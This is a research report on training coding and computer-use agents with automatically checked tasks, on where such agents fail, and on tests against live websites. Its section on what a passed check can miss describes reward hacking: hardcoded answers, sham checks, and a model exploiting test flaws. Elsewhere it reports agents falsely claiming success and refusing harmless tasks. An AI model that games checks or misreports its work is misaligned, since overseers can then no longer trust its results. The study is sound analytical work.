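Reinforcement learning lets a model practise tasks that nobody has recorded, as long as each attempt can be checked automatically. Software projects already had tests for this, and by early 2026 researchers at Alibaba had turned public code changes into about 800,000 training tasks. The largest open collection of checkable desktop tasks had 32,112 in May 2026. Training on such tasks clearly improved open computer-use models, but the best commercial models had scored higher before that collection came out, so public collections can't explain the whole rise in scores that year.

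### How a bug fix becomes a training task

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, build training tasks from pull requests. With tasks of this kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works roughly like this:

1. Researchers find a pull request that fixed a reported bug and separate the repair from the tests that came with it.
2. They restore the repository to its state just before the repair, inside a container, and add the tests.
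3. They run the tests without the repair and then with it. They keep the task only if the tests fail the first time and pass the second.
4. The model receives the bug report and a fresh copy of the broken code, and tries to fix it by reading files, editing them and running commands. It does this many times from the same starting point.
5. The tests run after each attempt. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.
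6. The training program adjusts the model so that the actions in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

According to the survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), agents typically make 8 to 16 attempts at each bug, with 15 to 50 actions per attempt.

A common version of step 6, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task with one another. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

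$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts pass, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight pass.

A model therefore has to succeed sometimes before this training can help it. If it completes a task with probability $p$, eight attempts include both a success and a failure with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. That is 83% when $p$ is 20% and 34% when $p$ is 5%. The first OSWorld agents that worked from screenshots completed about 5% of the tasks. Their successes probably came from a few easy tasks, so on most tasks all eight attempts would have failed and the agents would have learned nothing. This is one reason developers usually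 train on recorded demonstrations first.

### Do models learn easily checked tasks first?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this verifier's law and lists five properties that make a task suitable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and checks can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Bug fixes with good tests have the first four. Averaging test results over many attempts gives a rough version of the fifth.

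Wei supports the law by noting that most benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This is weak evidence because, as he also says, benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, so there are few to compare with. His stronger claim is that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. That is hard to refute, since one can always call an unsolved task unsolvable.

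The law would be weakened if models still failed an easily checked task after heavy training on it, or if they learned a skill as well from unreliable checks as from reliable ones. Short desktop tasks, such as filling blank cells, look like a different kind of exception because agents learned them later than software repair even though they are easy to check.

Wei would probably answer that people can make a task easier to check by preparing something beforehand, such as an answer key or a set of test cases. Programmers had done this for software, for their own reasons, but hardly anyone had done it for office programs. If the law refers to the checkers that actually exist, it can explain why coding came first, and it predicts that computer use should improve once someone builds checkers for it.

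### Mass-producing software tasks

The first collections of software tasks were small. SWE-Gym, from 2024, has 2,438 tasks, according to *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026). *MEnvAgent* (2026) attributes SWE-Gym's limited size to its reliance on manual curation. The same paper describes SWE-smith, which inserts artificial bugs into a limited number of working projects, so that one project can supply many tasks.

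By 2026, agents did much of the work of building tasks and their environments. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) released 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages with ready-made environments, and more than 120,000 others with installation instructions. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on an open model, mentions over 10,000 environments. Chen and colleagues' collection has 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 repositories, and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports about 800,000. These last two sets may well overlap, because Alibaba's Qwen team worked on both.

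Few code changes make usable tasks. Chen and colleagues got tasks from about 2% of the 33.3 million pull requests they started with. In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) kept 2,308 of 102,582 candidate changes, also about 2%, after requiring each change to improve the test results without breaking anything else. The public record of software work is so large that 2% was enough. Developers also discard tasks that are too easy to teach a model anything. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing tasks that a reference model already solved reliably.

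The gains from this training are less well documented than the number of tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, a survey, gives second-hand figures of 30% on SWE-bench Verified with supervised training alone and 55% with this training. Chen and colleagues report 75.3% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking after applying their method, but that score also reflects the model's other training. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith provide more direct evidence. According to *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from a computer-use project that shares several researchers with OpenCUA, both found a similar gain each time the number of tasks was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off at tens of thousands of tasks.

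### Why desktop tasks lacked verifiers

A checkable desktop task needs an instruction, a prepared machine and a program that computes the reward. Wang and colleagues say that an expert takes hours to write such a task by hand, and each new application needs its own setup and its own ways of checking the result.

A desktop task can also leave its results in several places. Suppose a user asks an agent to bookmark a supplier's page, copy its prices into a spreadsheet and email the file. The bookmark goes into the browser's profile, the prices into a document that may still be unsaved, and the email onto a server. A checker needs a different method for each. The verifiers in *OpenComputer* read saved files and profile databases, and query running programs through channels such as the browser's debugging protocol. Real websites are harder still, because logins and rate limits interfere and researchers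 can't reset the sites after each attempt.

Running the attempts was another problem. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *ComputerRL* that OSWorld's virtual machines used a lot of processing power, froze when many ran at once, and lost their network connections. OSWorld also had no built-in way to spread the virtual machines over several computers.

Desktop attempts take a lot of computation to process because they include screenshots, even though they don't necessarily have more steps than software attempts. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limited its agents to 50 turns, the top of the typical range for bug fixes. Anthropic estimates that 50 screenshots take up 50,000 to 90,000 tokens. With every step as a separate training example, one round of *SCALECUA*'s training took 750 seconds. Grouping the steps and keeping only a window of recent screenshots cut this to 265 seconds.

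Where no checker exists, a language model can judge whether an attempt succeeded. *OpenComputer* compares both methods with human verdicts on 120 completed tasks. The programmed checkers agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks (94.2%) and the model judge on 95 (79.2%). Screenshots can hide small mistakes, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones. But much of the checkers' lead came from debugging. Before an automatic repair process corrected them, they agreed with people only 85.2% of the time. That process used a language model to find runs where the checker's verdict looked wrong.

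### Building verifiers for the desktop

Lai and colleagues manually collected tasks with functions that check the results, then expanded the set to about 8,000. They trained models with nine billion parameters on successful attempts by other models, then used a subset of the tasks for reinforcement learning on up to several thousand virtual machines. Progress stalled after a few hundred training steps as the model stopped exploring. The model improved again when they alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training on its own earlier successes. Their agent could also call ready-made commands for some applications, so its score doesn't measure only its ability to use the screen.

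ByteDance relied much more on model judges, according to its *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025). Programs scored the agent's play in browser games, and GPT-4o checked its answers to web research questions against reference answers. General tasks on 690 websites had no reference answers, so UI-TARS-2 itself judged those attempts from the text record and the last five screenshots. In a test on 300 attempts labelled by people, this judge fairly often marked failed attempts as successful.

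In CUA-GYM, coding agents write the whole task. One agent prepares the starting state on one virtual machine and the finished state on another. A second agent writes the reward program from the instruction and the two machines. It doesn't see the first agent's scripts, because it might then only check that the same procedure had been followed. The agents revise their work until the reward program can tell the two states apart. Language models then vote on the task's quality, and a strong agent attempts it to show that it is possible. Wang and colleagues also had agents build 94 imitation web applications that researchers can reset, and combined them with 16 desktop programs.

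Lv and colleagues used a similar division of labour and then adapted the tasks' difficulty to the model. Their system split failed tasks into easier ones and combined solved tasks into harder ones. During training, they favoured tasks that the model completed about half the time, because those produce the most informative mixture of successes and failures.

In the table, CUA-GYM's results are for OSWorld-Verified, and its two rows are for a smaller and a larger model. The starting score for ComputerRL is estimated from Lai and colleagues' statement that reinforcement learning improved performance by 66%.

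| Source | Date | Training tasks | Reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Aug 2025 | Subset of about 8,000 | Hand-built checks | about 29% | 48.9% |
| *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* | Sep 2025 | Mostly browser tasks | Mostly model judges | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, smaller | May 2026 | 10,858 | Generated programs | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, larger | May 2026 | 10,858 | Generated programs | 62.2% | 72.6% |
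| Lv and colleagues | Jul 2026 | Nearly 3,000 | Generated programs | 41.8% | 68.7% |

The CUA-GYM experiment most clearly separates the effects of reinforcement learning from those of imitation. Wang and colleagues first trained their models on 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning. The smaller model scored about 53% after the first stage, no better than before it, so its improvement came during reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison of runs with 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the largest set produced the highest peak score. The biggest runs used only one random seed each, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

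Lv and colleagues report the largest gain, 27 points, but their generated tasks covered the same ten application domains as OSWorld, so the model may have learned those programs more than general desktop use. Wang and colleagues' models gained only 3.7 and 2.0 points on WebArena, whose sites were not among the imitation sites they were trained on.

OSWorld scores can also be a poor guide to how well small models do on other tasks. *OpenComputer* reports no training run, but tests existing models on 1,000 tasks in 33 applications. EvoCUA-8B, a small computer-use model, scores 46.1% on OSWorld-Verified but completes only 10.9% of these tasks, while GPT-5.4 drops only from 75.0% to 68.3%. Narrow training may not be the cause, because Qwen-3.5-9B, the general model that Lv and colleagues started from, drops just as sharply, from 41.8% to 7.8%.

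### What a passed check can miss

Tests show only that a program behaves correctly in the cases they cover. Suppose a bug affects dates in leap years and the tests cover only 29 February 2024. A model could earn a reward of 1 either by correcting the calendar code or by adding a line that returns the expected answer for that one date.

Some checks don't run the code. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that simple validation can accept environments in which the intended tests never run. Chen and colleagues found their task-building agents writing sham checks that searched the source files for text from the repair instead of running the program. On a set of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote checks that distinguished the broken code from the repaired code in 85.0% of cases, but in only 77.8% by a method that Chen and colleagues accepted. A model trained against a sham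 check could earn its reward by inserting the expected text in the source files.

These agents were building tasks, not training on them, so the result shows that models find such shortcuts but not that RLVR teaches them to. GPT-5.6 Sol also exploited flaws in METR's software tests, but that does not show that RLVR taught it to. Rewarding whatever passes would still encourage such shortcuts, and Chen and colleagues tried to prevent them by having a language model reject sham checks as the agents wrote them.

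A short calculation shows why some faulty checkers do more harm than others. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, $f$ the chance that the checker accepts a failure, and $m$ the chance that it rejects a success. The expected reward is

$$E[R] = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (1-f-m)\,p.$$

If errors are random and $f + m$ is below 1, a higher success rate still earns a higher reward, so the errors slow learning but don't reverse it. For example, with $f$ at 25% and $m$ at 10%, the reward rises with the success rate 65% as fast as it would with a perfect checker.

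This may be why UI-TARS-2 improved despite its lenient judge. ByteDance's own explanation is that failed attempts often contain many correct steps, which are worth rewarding anyway. It inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of exploitation. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier project, ZeroGUI, in which false acceptances made training unstable. Noisy judges therefore hinder computer-use training, but the UI-TARS-2 result is evidence that clean verification isn't required.

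The calculation changes if the model can influence $f$. With the error rates above, an agent that completes the task 40% of the time has an expected reward of 0.51. A trick that the checker wrongly accepts 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9, so training would favour the trick.

Desktop verifiers can allow such tricks. CUA-GYM's reward programs check only the final state, so they can't distinguish a careful edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. Lv and colleagues found that 94.5% of their generated checkers ran, but in a human audit the checkers agreed with experts in only 82.5% of cases. *OpenComputer* set aside 17 generated tasks because programs couldn't reliably check every requirement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connected the right boxes.

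### Did verifiers cause the rise in 2026?

CUA-GYM and *OpenComputer* appeared in May 2026, too late to have caused most of the rise. Holo3 had already scored 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified in April. Wang and colleagues also list GPT-5.5 at 78.7% and the open model Kimi K2.6 at 73.1%, both above their own best result.

Training with private verifiers could still explain the improvement in computer use. ComputerRL demonstrated the method in August 2025, and a large company could have built its own tasks well before then. Scores on OSWorld-Verified rose 28 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, about as much as Lv and colleagues gained from desktop practice, while coding scores rose less. But recorded demonstrations or a better harness could have produced the same pattern, and the leading developers haven't published enough to distinguish these explanations.

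To settle whether verifiers drove the rise in scores, a developer could train two copies of a model with the same computing budget, one with checkable desktop tasks and one without, and test both on applications that neither had practised on. Outsiders could compare how much scores rose on different kinds of task. If verifiers drove the rise, scores should have grown faster on work whose outcome a program can read, such as cell values and settings, than on work that someone has to look at, such as the layout of a diagram. Equal growth on both would suggest that the cause was demonstrations or generally better models.

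Coding agents may also have helped computer-use agents develop by building their training environments, which neither the capability ladder nor the domain-by-domain view describes. In CUA-GYM, coding agents wrote the setup scripts, reward programs and imitation websites, work that would have taken experts hours per task. The desktop still needed its own verifiers, consistent with the domain-by-domain view, but these took much less work to build once coding agents were good enough. Coding agents could also make it easier to build verifiers for other kinds of work that leave results a program can read. A coding agent can write a checker for the totals in a set of accounts far more easily than one for the quality of a legal argument.

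## Where agents fail during a task

A final score doesn't show where an agent went wrong. Researchers who read the trajectories found that in 2024, computer-use agents failed mostly by clicking in the wrong place. By mid-2026, they could usually operate the screen, but they lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived partway through the task, and submitted work without checking important details. Agents that work through text make many of the same mistakes when no test exposes them.

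### From missed clicks to lost requirements

According to METR, Xie and colleagues traced about 75% of the OSWorld failures they examined to inaccurate clicks. This fits the capability ladder's prediction that agents would plan sensibly but execute badly. But a missed click can hide other weaknesses, because an agent stuck at the first menu never reaches the later steps where it might, for example, use the wrong formula. Many of these runs would probably have failed anyway, since GPT-4 did badly even when the accessibility tree gave it the positions of on-screen elements.

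Other mistakes were visible by mid-2025. In *ChatGPT Agent*, Lee (2025) describes giving browser agents a picture of a grocery list with 16 items to buy. OpenAI's Operator read "Bananas (5)" as "Bananas 15" and left out the Cheerios. Even after Lee corrected the list, Operator put only 13 items in the cart. Its successor, ChatGPT Agent, copied 15 items correctly but missed the onions, an error that has nothing to do with aiming the mouse. This is only one reviewer's anecdote.

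A year later, Li and colleagues attributed under 4% of the failures on WeaveBench to misreading the screen. Models had become better at finding buttons. The causes of failure also shifted partly because the tests used longer tasks, which gave agents more opportunities to forget something.

### How small errors add up

The earlier formula for long tasks, $p^n$ for $n$ steps with a success rate of $p$ each, assumes that the agent never repairs an error. At $p = 0.99$, it gives a 74% chance of success for 30 steps and 5% for 300.

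Repairs change this a great deal. Suppose the agent notices and fixes a share $r$ of its errors before they do any harm. The chance of success becomes

$$P = \bigl[1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr]^n.$$

| Share of errors repaired | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5% |
| Half | 86% | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 97% | 74% |

If two agents make mistakes at the same rate per step, but one repairs nine in ten of its mistakes and the other repairs none, the first completes a 300-step task as often as the second completes a 30-step task.

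Coding agents get much of their advantage on long tasks from error messages that help them correct mistakes early. If an agent renames a function but misses a file that still uses the old name, the next test run stops with an error that gives the file and line. The agent then fixes the mistake in a step or two. A computer-use agent that types $481 into an expense form instead of $418 gets no such message. The form accepts the number, and the mistake may go unnoticed until someone compares the claim with the receipt.

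When no test covers a requirement, though, a coding agent is in much the same position as the agent filling in the form.

### What went wrong in OSWorld 2.0

The developers of OSWorld 2.0 tagged each task with one or more of ten challenges, such as following a tutorial or reconciling conflicting records. A low score on tasks with a particular tag doesn't prove that the challenge caused the failures, because an agent may have gone wrong before reaching it. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, the researchers therefore examined trajectories from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and labelled what happened at each challenge:

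- Handled: the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it, possibly through a legitimate workaround.
- Blocked: the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it.
- Untested: the agent never reached the challenge, failed for an unrelated reason, or took a shortcut past it.

The researchers concluded that agents were weakest when success depended on hidden state, meaning facts that the instruction doesn't supply or that change during the task. In 43 of the 108 tasks, the agent had to infer something unstated, such as employee details that appear only in an earlier expense report. It had to keep track of many items in 43 tasks too, though not necessarily the same ones. Conflicting or outdated information appeared in 39 tasks, and new information arrived during 10.

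One purchase-order task combines several of these difficulties. A chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5, which did most of its work through code, edited the workbook's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed a colleague's approval of a Salesforce purchase, and neither failure came from a missed click.

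Agents also missed requirements that the instruction stated explicitly, such as a file format or a naming rule. When evidence was missing, they often guessed instead of asking the simulated user. In the weaker runs of a visa-document task, agents submitted an incomplete application without requesting the required financial evidence.

Agents didn't always act on the problems they noticed. One agent saw that the machine had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files and filled the disk. In the expense-claim task, an agent read the rules for account codes and compared the bank charges, but the report it submitted could still contain wrong fields or lack supporting documents. Verification took up 9.8% of the agents' activity, almost as much as execution, at 10.1%. They seem to have checked the wrong things or failed to correct the problems they found.

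Every model examined spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair combined. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. These agents failed most of their tasks, so a lack of mistakes to fix doesn't explain the low share. They could perhaps have repaired more if they had tried, as the agents that Bang and colleagues tested did when told to.

GPT-5.5's strict completion rate was about the same with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, so it was not failing simply because it ran out of steps.

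Perception and timing still caused some failures. In the task with the moving pop-up, the agent can find the close button in the screenshot and choose the right coordinates, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. Opus 4.7 also had lower average partial scores on tasks that need visual precision (43.9%) or media editing (44.0%) than on tasks where information changes partway through (about 45% or 46%), so hidden state was not clearly harder than visual work for this model. These raw averages don't isolate causes, but they are a reason not to treat perception as solved.

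### The same agent on six platforms

*OS-Omni* adds evidence on whether long tasks are the main obstacle. Its first release has 48 tasks for each of six platforms, plus 12 workflows that combine a desktop with an Android phone. People needed an average of 67.5 steps but only 201 seconds per task. Agents worked from screenshots and could not use a shell. The table gives success rates for people and the three best models.

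| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |

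The developers adjusted the tasks so that people would need a similar number of steps on each of the six platforms, and people succeeded about equally often on all of them. Task length therefore can't explain why Opus 5.5 completed twice as many tasks on Linux as on iOS. It also completed 10 of the 12 desktop-and-phone workflows, which suggests it could coordinate longer jobs, though 12 tasks are too few to establish this.

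Less practice is a plausible reason that agents scored lowest on macOS and iOS. Developers can run Linux, websites and Android emulators in large numbers, while OS-Omni's macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware, which probably makes those training environments the hardest to multiply. The low scores are therefore consistent with the domain-by-domain view. But the platforms also differ in how agents issue actions. Agents on Linux write short Python commands for the mouse and keyboard, while agents on iOS fill in a structured action format, so some of the gap may come from the harness.

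Several failures described in *OS-Omni* resemble those in OSWorld 2.0. In an imitation banking app, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel app, an agent made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and a required one was missing. Agents also lost copied information, clicked neighbouring controls, ignored dialogs, and made edits without saving them.

The test setup may have caused some of the forgetting. By default, an agent received only the current screenshot and its three most recent steps and screenshots. If it had read a price twenty steps earlier and not repeated it since, the price was no longer in the model's input. A harness with a longer history or a notepad might prevent such errors with the same model.

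### Repeated attempts without a screen

Text-based agents also overlook requirements in everyday tasks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 tasks based on requests to personal assistants, such as planning a trip or checking a bill. The agents worked through a terminal, tool calls and programming interfaces. Workspaces contained a median of 188 files, some outdated or contradictory. An agent passed a task only if it met every requirement.

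In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group could reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing showed one venue as open, but an email showed that it was closed for a private event. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. The user had also asked for the names of all the files behind the decision, and 331 attempts failed only because they left some out. Under strict scoring, these attempts received zero, the same score as recommending the closed venue.

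Whether the agent left out its sources depended partly on the harness. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed only because they didn't name sources, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. The model could clearly meet this requirement, but it did so far less often in Codex.

Koc and colleagues ran each task three times at every setting to measure consistency. The last row of the table shows what GPT-6 Astra's results would be if every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success.

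| | Single attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Average of all model and harness pairs | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |
| Astra, if failures were random | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |

Astra's successes and failures were both more consistent than chance would predict. It failed about 25% of the tasks all three times, and those tasks account for about two thirds of its failed attempts. Random slips of the kind the $p^n$ formula describes can't easily explain this. Astra seems to have had particular weaknesses that those tasks exposed each time, or else the scoring was faulty.

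Another 26% of the tasks had mixed results, which matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended. Some of the variation came from the grading. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. In a separate check of individual requirements, human annotators confirmed only 64 of the 80 failures the model had reported.

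Agents that can use a screen also get mixed results. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports on MacAgentBench, where nearly 60% of the tasks need both graphical clicks and commands. The best setup solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts but only 58.6% all four times. This gap of about 27 points is close to Astra's 26 on ShellBench, although the tasks and numbers of attempts differ.

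The median ShellBench run took between 1.3 and 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness. The agents had the text interface that suits coding agents, but they had no test suite to reveal what they had left out. Their failures suggest that missing feedback can cause failures even in short tasks.

### Do coding agents reach the same limit?

Coding agents have similar problems on long tasks. When Terminal-Bench launched with 80 command-line tasks, its developers listed chaining actions and reasoning over long contexts among the agents' main weaknesses. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three difficulties that recur in both command-line and desktop work. Early errors distort later decisions, relevant facts become harder to find as the history grows, and agents lose track of which requirements they have met.

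Ma and colleagues tried the same remedy on both kinds of work. Their harness divides the job among three roles, normally filled by the same model. A manager keeps a record of requirements, outputs and known facts, and sets one subtask at a time. An executor performs each subtask with a fresh context, so earlier rounds don't distract it. An auditor then inspects the machine without changing anything. The manager marks a requirement complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

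| Benchmark | Model | Before | After | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 25% |
| WeaveBench | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 60% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 34.3% | 18% |

The gains on all three benchmarks are good evidence of a shared weakness, because neither the models nor their skill with a mouse had changed. This gives the capability ladder some support, because keeping track of a task seems to be a general skill that matters both in a terminal and on a desktop. But the auditor also does part of what a test suite does for a programmer, so the gains may come as much from the added checking as from the better record.

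However, the shared weakness does not explain most of the desktop failures. The harness removed a quarter of Qwen's failures on the command line but only 6% of those on OSWorld 2.0, and even that gain may have another cause. The starting score of 2.8% matches the score *OSWORLD 2.0* reports for Qwen with its reasoning mode off and one action per step, whereas the new harness allowed the use of either the screen or the command line. Opus 4.7 gained more but still failed about two thirds of its tasks.

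Coding agents also struggle with long professional tasks outside software. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes a test in which the average success rate across all systems was 2.6% on the hardest group of tasks. Codex completed 8.6% of that group, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed none. One configuration used $630 of computing power and 763 million tokens but succeeded only 2.9% of the time.

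## Tests on live websites

Researchers controlled most of the machines and websites in the tests described so far. On the open web, site owners can redesign their pages overnight or block automated visitors. Independent tests on live sites produced much lower scores than developers had reported. OpenAI reported an 87% success rate for its browser agent Operator, while two outside teams measured 61% and 69% on other sets of tasks. Anti-bot defences probably explain little of that difference, because the team that measured 61% excluded sites with strong bot protection. In a 2026 test that kept many of these defences in place, the best of eight models completed a third of its tasks.

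### Why a live site is harder than a copy

Web tasks go out of date, unlike a SWE-bench problem from 2023, which is the same today. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that 47% of 650 tasks sampled from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of recorded web tasks, no longer worked or had outdated recorded solutions.

The same site can also look different to two visitors. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) audited WebVoyager, a widely used set of 643 tasks on 15 live sites. It notes that the sports site ESPN may show or hide a sport on its home page depending on the visitor's location, and that visitors in the EU may have to deal with a cookie notice first. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, many of which had passed. Researchers who reused the benchmark had moved the dates forward in different ways, which changed the difficulty because an agent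 may have to click through a calendar month by month.

Logins interrupt web agents in ways that coding agents working in a local folder rarely encounter. A site may end a session after a period of inactivity, or ask for a code sent to the user's phone. The agent then finds a login page where it expected a shopping basket, and may be unable to continue without help.

A correct answer based on live websites can go out of date. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested command-line agents on 77 everyday tasks that depend on the live web, such as choosing a product or planning a trip, and checked the agents' claims against the pages they cited. When the researchers judged the same answers again, the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30. Fresh runs 30 days apart showed no such decline, so the scores probably fell because details on the cited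 pages, such as prices, had changed.

### How sites tell programs from people

Site owners tried to keep out programs long before AI agents existed, because some programs copy content, try stolen passwords or buy up tickets. Their defences combine network evidence, such as how many requests come from one address and whether that address has a history of abuse, with evidence from the browser and the visitor's behaviour. The browser's technical details form a fingerprint that can differ between a program and a person, and people move the mouse and type in irregular ways. Depending on the result, the site may show the page as usual, limit the number of requests, refuse access or present a CAPTCHA.

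A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for a person and hard for a program, such as picking out the traffic lights in a set of pictures. It interrupts an agent's task at an unpredictable point. Some agents hand control back to the user, who may have gone to do something else. Others repeat the same action until they run out of steps.

Interruptions such as CAPTCHAs limit how often an agent can finish a task unattended, however capable it is. If a task requires four sites and each has an independent 10% chance of showing a CAPTCHA, the agent gets through without an interruption only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of the time.

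*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) tested scraping programs, automated browsers and web agents on specially built websites with various defences. Individual defences varied widely in effectiveness, while combinations blocked most of the tools. A few agents got past all the defences. Agents whose developers advertised them as hard to detect did not necessarily do better, and some may have been easier to spot. A block is therefore poor evidence about an agent's skill, since a site can block an agent that would have done the task well.

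### Claimed and measured success

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, to measure how well agents use websites while keeping interference from other factors as low as possible. They removed sites with strong bot protection, started each agent on the right site and told it not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt.

Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, and Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. SeeAct, from early 2024, scored highest of those four. Its lead over the newer ones is too small to mean much, but there was no sign that a year of work on them had helped.

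Several developers had by then reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues showed how easy that benchmark was by testing a program that only searched Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also relied partly on the agent's final message, and agents sometimes claimed to have done things they hadn't.

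Akkil and colleagues kept WebVoyager's format but tightened the rules. They specified which site the agent must use, set dates relative to the day of the test and dropped questions a model could answer from memory. Operator scored 68.6% overall, with scores ranging from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which develops its own web agents, so they had a stake in the results.

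Removing the easy questions explains only a little of the drop from 87%. Akkil and colleagues estimate that these questions made up about 15% of the original benchmark. Even if Operator had answered all of them correctly in OpenAI's test, it would have completed $(87 - 15)/85 \approx 85\%$ of the remaining tasks. The stricter rules, the rewritten tasks, differences in judging and any changes to Operator would have to explain the remaining drop of about 16 points.

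Blocking caused few of the failures on Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues attribute 57.7% of Operator's errors to filters and sorting, and another 19.6% to navigation. Operator often overlooked a numerical or time limit in the instruction, or entered the wrong range. It completed 83.1% of the tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, but all six agents did much worse on longer tasks. Their average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points on tasks of six to ten steps and by another 15.4 points on the longest. These mistakes resemble the missed requirements in OSWorld 2.0, so blocking by websites can't be the main reason browser agents were weak in early 2025.

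Later tests with newer models did not beat Operator's score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported 22 runs using two harnesses designed for web tasks, SeeAct and Browser Use. The best score was 42.3%, by GPT-5 in SeeAct, and that run cost $171. Claude Sonnet 4 scored nearly the same in Browser Use, 40.0%, but its run cost $1,577, about nine times as much. The choice of model and harness therefore greatly affected whether people could afford to use such an agent.

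### Purchases, bookings and applications

Online-Mind2Web mainly tests whether agents can find things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, tested whether they can buy, book and apply for things, with 153 tasks on 144 live sites. The difficulty is that a successful run would place a real order or send a real job application. The researchers solved this in three steps:

1. A person completes the task and identifies the request that would make it final, such as the one that submits the order.
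2. An agent attempts the same task on the real site. Everything it does before that request goes through normally.
3. When the agent sends the final request, a browser extension records the contents and stops it before it reaches the site.

A language model then compares the agent's run and submission with the person's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate, 33.3%, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 26.1%. GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5%, although it scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified. Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge and could have favoured its own runs, but human reviewers passed slightly more of them (34.6%).

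Zhang and colleagues found that anti-bot and verification systems frequently blocked the agents, whose typing and mouse use did not look human. But all eight models used the same harness and browser, so the sites' defences alone are unlikely to explain why Sonnet 4.6 completed five times as many tasks as GPT-5.4. Agents also refused harmless tasks because the tasks had real consequences, or stopped before the final step, so some of the differences between models may reflect how cautious their developers made them. Every task was possible, since a person had completed each one in the same recording environment.

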